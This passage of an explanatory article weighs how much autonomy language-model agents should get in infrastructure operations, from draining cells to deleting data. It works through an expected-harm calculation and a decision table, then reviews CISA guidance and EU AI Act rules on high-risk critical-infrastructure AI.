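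- *How far can a mistake spread?* An error in one cell leaves healthy cells to take over, whereas an error in a setting that every machine reads may not.
- *Must several machines agree on the answer?* If they must, they need a consensus protocol, and a model can at most supply a suggestion for them to commit.

The answers about undoing, speed and spread have to be weighed together. Let harm be the share of users affected multiplied by the number of minutes, so that an outage for 10% of users lasting ten minutes counts as 1. Let *b* be the harm an agent prevents by acting at once instead of waiting for approval, *h* the extra harm if it acts wrongly, and *p* the chance that it is wrong. If a reviewer would have caught every mistake, acting alone is better on average when

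(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*, which means *p* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

Suppose one cell that serves 10% of users is failing and approval takes ten minutes, so *b* is 1. If the agent drains the wrong cell, it disrupts another 10% of users for five minutes, so *h* is 0.5. Acting alone is then better than waiting for approval as long as the agent is wrong less than two thirds of the time, which even a mediocre agent would achieve.

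If the agent instead responds to the same outage by changing a global setting, a mistake would take the whole service down for an hour. With *h* at 60, the agent can be wrong in at most one case in 61, or 1.6%. To establish that with 95% confidence, an operator would need 182 correct decisions in a row, on independent incidents that resemble future ones. A team with a few serious outages a year would need decades to see that many. If the action is deleting the only copy of a database, nobody can put a sensible upper limit on *h*.

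This calculation overstates the benefit of approval, since real reviewers miss some mistakes. It also understates the risk of autonomy for a company that could not survive one disaster and so shouldn't decide by averages.

### Ten decisions

An operator can give a model one of four roles. A model that *advises* reads the evidence and reports what it finds. One that *proposes* also drafts the exact change for a person to approve. One that *acts behind a guard* makes the change without approval if the change passes fixed checks. One that *stays out* has no part in the decision when it is made, although it may have helped write the rule beforehand.

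In the table, a task is one running copy of a program, and a feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. The roles are judgements based on the five questions. A role is disputed if a careful operator could choose differently.

| Decision | Can the right answer be specified? | Can it be undone? | How fast? | How far can a mistake spread? | Must machines agree? | Role for a model |
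|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | Yes | Not if two leaders accept writes | Seconds or less | All the group's data | Yes | Stay out |
| Forced quorum recovery | Only if the state of the missing machines is known | No | Minutes to hours | All the group's data | Yes, but too few can respond | Advise |
| Regional failover | Partly | Traffic yes, diverged data no | Seconds to minutes | The region and those that take over its load | Yes, if a database changes leader | Propose (disputed) |
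| Draining a cell | The limits, but not which cell | Yes | Minutes | One cell, or more if others overload | Only on how many are drained | Act behind a guard |
| Adding capacity | The limits, but not the need | Yes, at a cost | Minutes | One service and whatever it relies on | No | Act behind a guard |
| Restarting a task | Yes after a crash, not for a slowdown | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | One copy, or more if others overload | Only in a consensus group | Act behind a guard |
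| Disabling a feature flag | Partly | Usually | Minutes | Everyone who uses the feature | No | Act behind a guard (disputed) |
| Pushing global configuration | The stages, but not the content | The setting yes, the outage no | Usually hours | Every machine | No | Propose (disputed) |
| Changing DNS | Order and format, but not always the target | Slowly, because machines store old answers | Minutes | Everyone who looks up the name | On which version is newest | Propose (disputed) |
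| Deleting data | For expired data, but not as a repair | Only with a delay or a backup | Rarely urgent | Everyone who relies on the data | On what has been deleted, if there are copies | Advise |

AWS is currently stricter than this, since its operations agent needs approval for every change. Google is closer to it. Its gateway, Actus, lets agents perform drains and add capacity, and the company wants agents to handle familiar task failures on their own. The paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues does not discuss leader election, quorum recovery, DNS or deletion, so it is not evidence that Google would trust an agent with any of those.

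Whether regional failover should stay deterministic is disputed because fixed rules have handled it badly, as at GitHub in 2018, where an agent with more context might have objected. But an agent can also be wrong about which region is healthy, and once both regions have accepted writes, operators can't simply switch back. If the failover moves only traffic and doesn't change any database's leader, it resembles a large drain, and a model could reasonably perform it behind a guard.

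Changing a feature flag is easy to reverse but can still cause harm. Google prefers flags when a rollback would remove too many other changes, and Anthropic already lets an agent turn new features up and down. However, a flag usually takes effect for everyone at once, and switching a feature off may send users back to old code that nobody has run for months. A guard could let the model change only flags that engineers have recently tested both on and off. Without a list of such flags, the model should propose changes rather than make them.

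The dispute over global configuration is mainly about speed. Cloudflare sends out new bot-detection data every few minutes because attackers adapt quickly. A person can't approve every file at that rate, but a fixed program can check each one and release it in stages without knowing why the content changed. If a change goes to 1% of machines first and stops automatically when errors rise, it isn't dangerous in the way a global push is, and a model might be allowed to start the first stage without approval.

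Routine DNS changes are a poor use of a language model, because DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of records and ordinary software can calculate most of them. Operators disagree about whether a model should make unusual changes during an outage, such as pointing a name at a backup site. A quick change could save users a long wait, but machines that have stored a wrong answer keep using it after the record is corrected. For this reason, some operators would keep models out of DNS altogether.

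Operators can also change the answers in the table by changing the system. Railway's 48-hour delay made deleting a disk reversible, so an agent that deletes the wrong one now causes an outage instead of a permanent loss. Such redesigns often improve safety more than arguing over which role the model should have, and they also protect against engineers' mistakes.

### Official guidance and law

The most direct official statement on language models and control is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment in places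 such as dams and wastewater plants.

According to the guidance, AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They define "safety" strictly as physical safety, which means preventing harm to people or property, so their advice doesn't cover a database failover that only makes a website unavailable. It comes closer to covering a data centre's generators and cooling, which are physical equipment.

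CISA and its partners don't ask operators to keep AI out of control systems entirely. They recommend these limits, among others:

- Operators should first consider whether an established technology already meets the need.
- They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices and AI may be too slow for strict timing requirements.
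- Every AI-enabled process should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the switch.
- Staff should keep the manual skills they would need if the AI failed.

The agencies place language models mainly in business networks, where the models might analyse data exported from the plant. They describe simpler predictive models as the usual choice closer to the machines. Operators are not required to follow this advice.

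The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't specify which decisions need a fixed rule. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as human oversight, technical documentation and cybersecurity.

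Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the high-risk category covers only safety components that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only when a member state has designated the operator using them as a critical entity. The listed sectors include DNS, cloud and data centre services. The Commission's example of a high-risk system is one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not in the category. An agent that drains cells or restarts tasks would probably not be either, because its mistakes mostly affect availability.

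The draft dates from May, and EU lawmakers changed the definition in July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, performance or service efficiency are not safety components, but a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. An agent that manages the cloud on which a hospital or an emergency call centre depends is a difficult case. Its operator would describe its purpose as keeping services available, while a regulator could argue that its failure would endanger health and safety.

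An agent that only gives advice can still be high-risk. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, a system that detects anomalies to support people's decisions on power grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, although one that only warns the grid's control centre of likely outages is not. Adding an approval button doesn't exempt an agent either, because human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes.

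These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses in the same annex. High-risk systems already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Operators often replace the model behind an agent, and a regulator might treat a replacement as a significant change.

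The category could also grow. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission, in a review published on 22 May 2026, said it would monitor a proposal to include systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. That wording would probably cover an agent that moves traffic between data centres.
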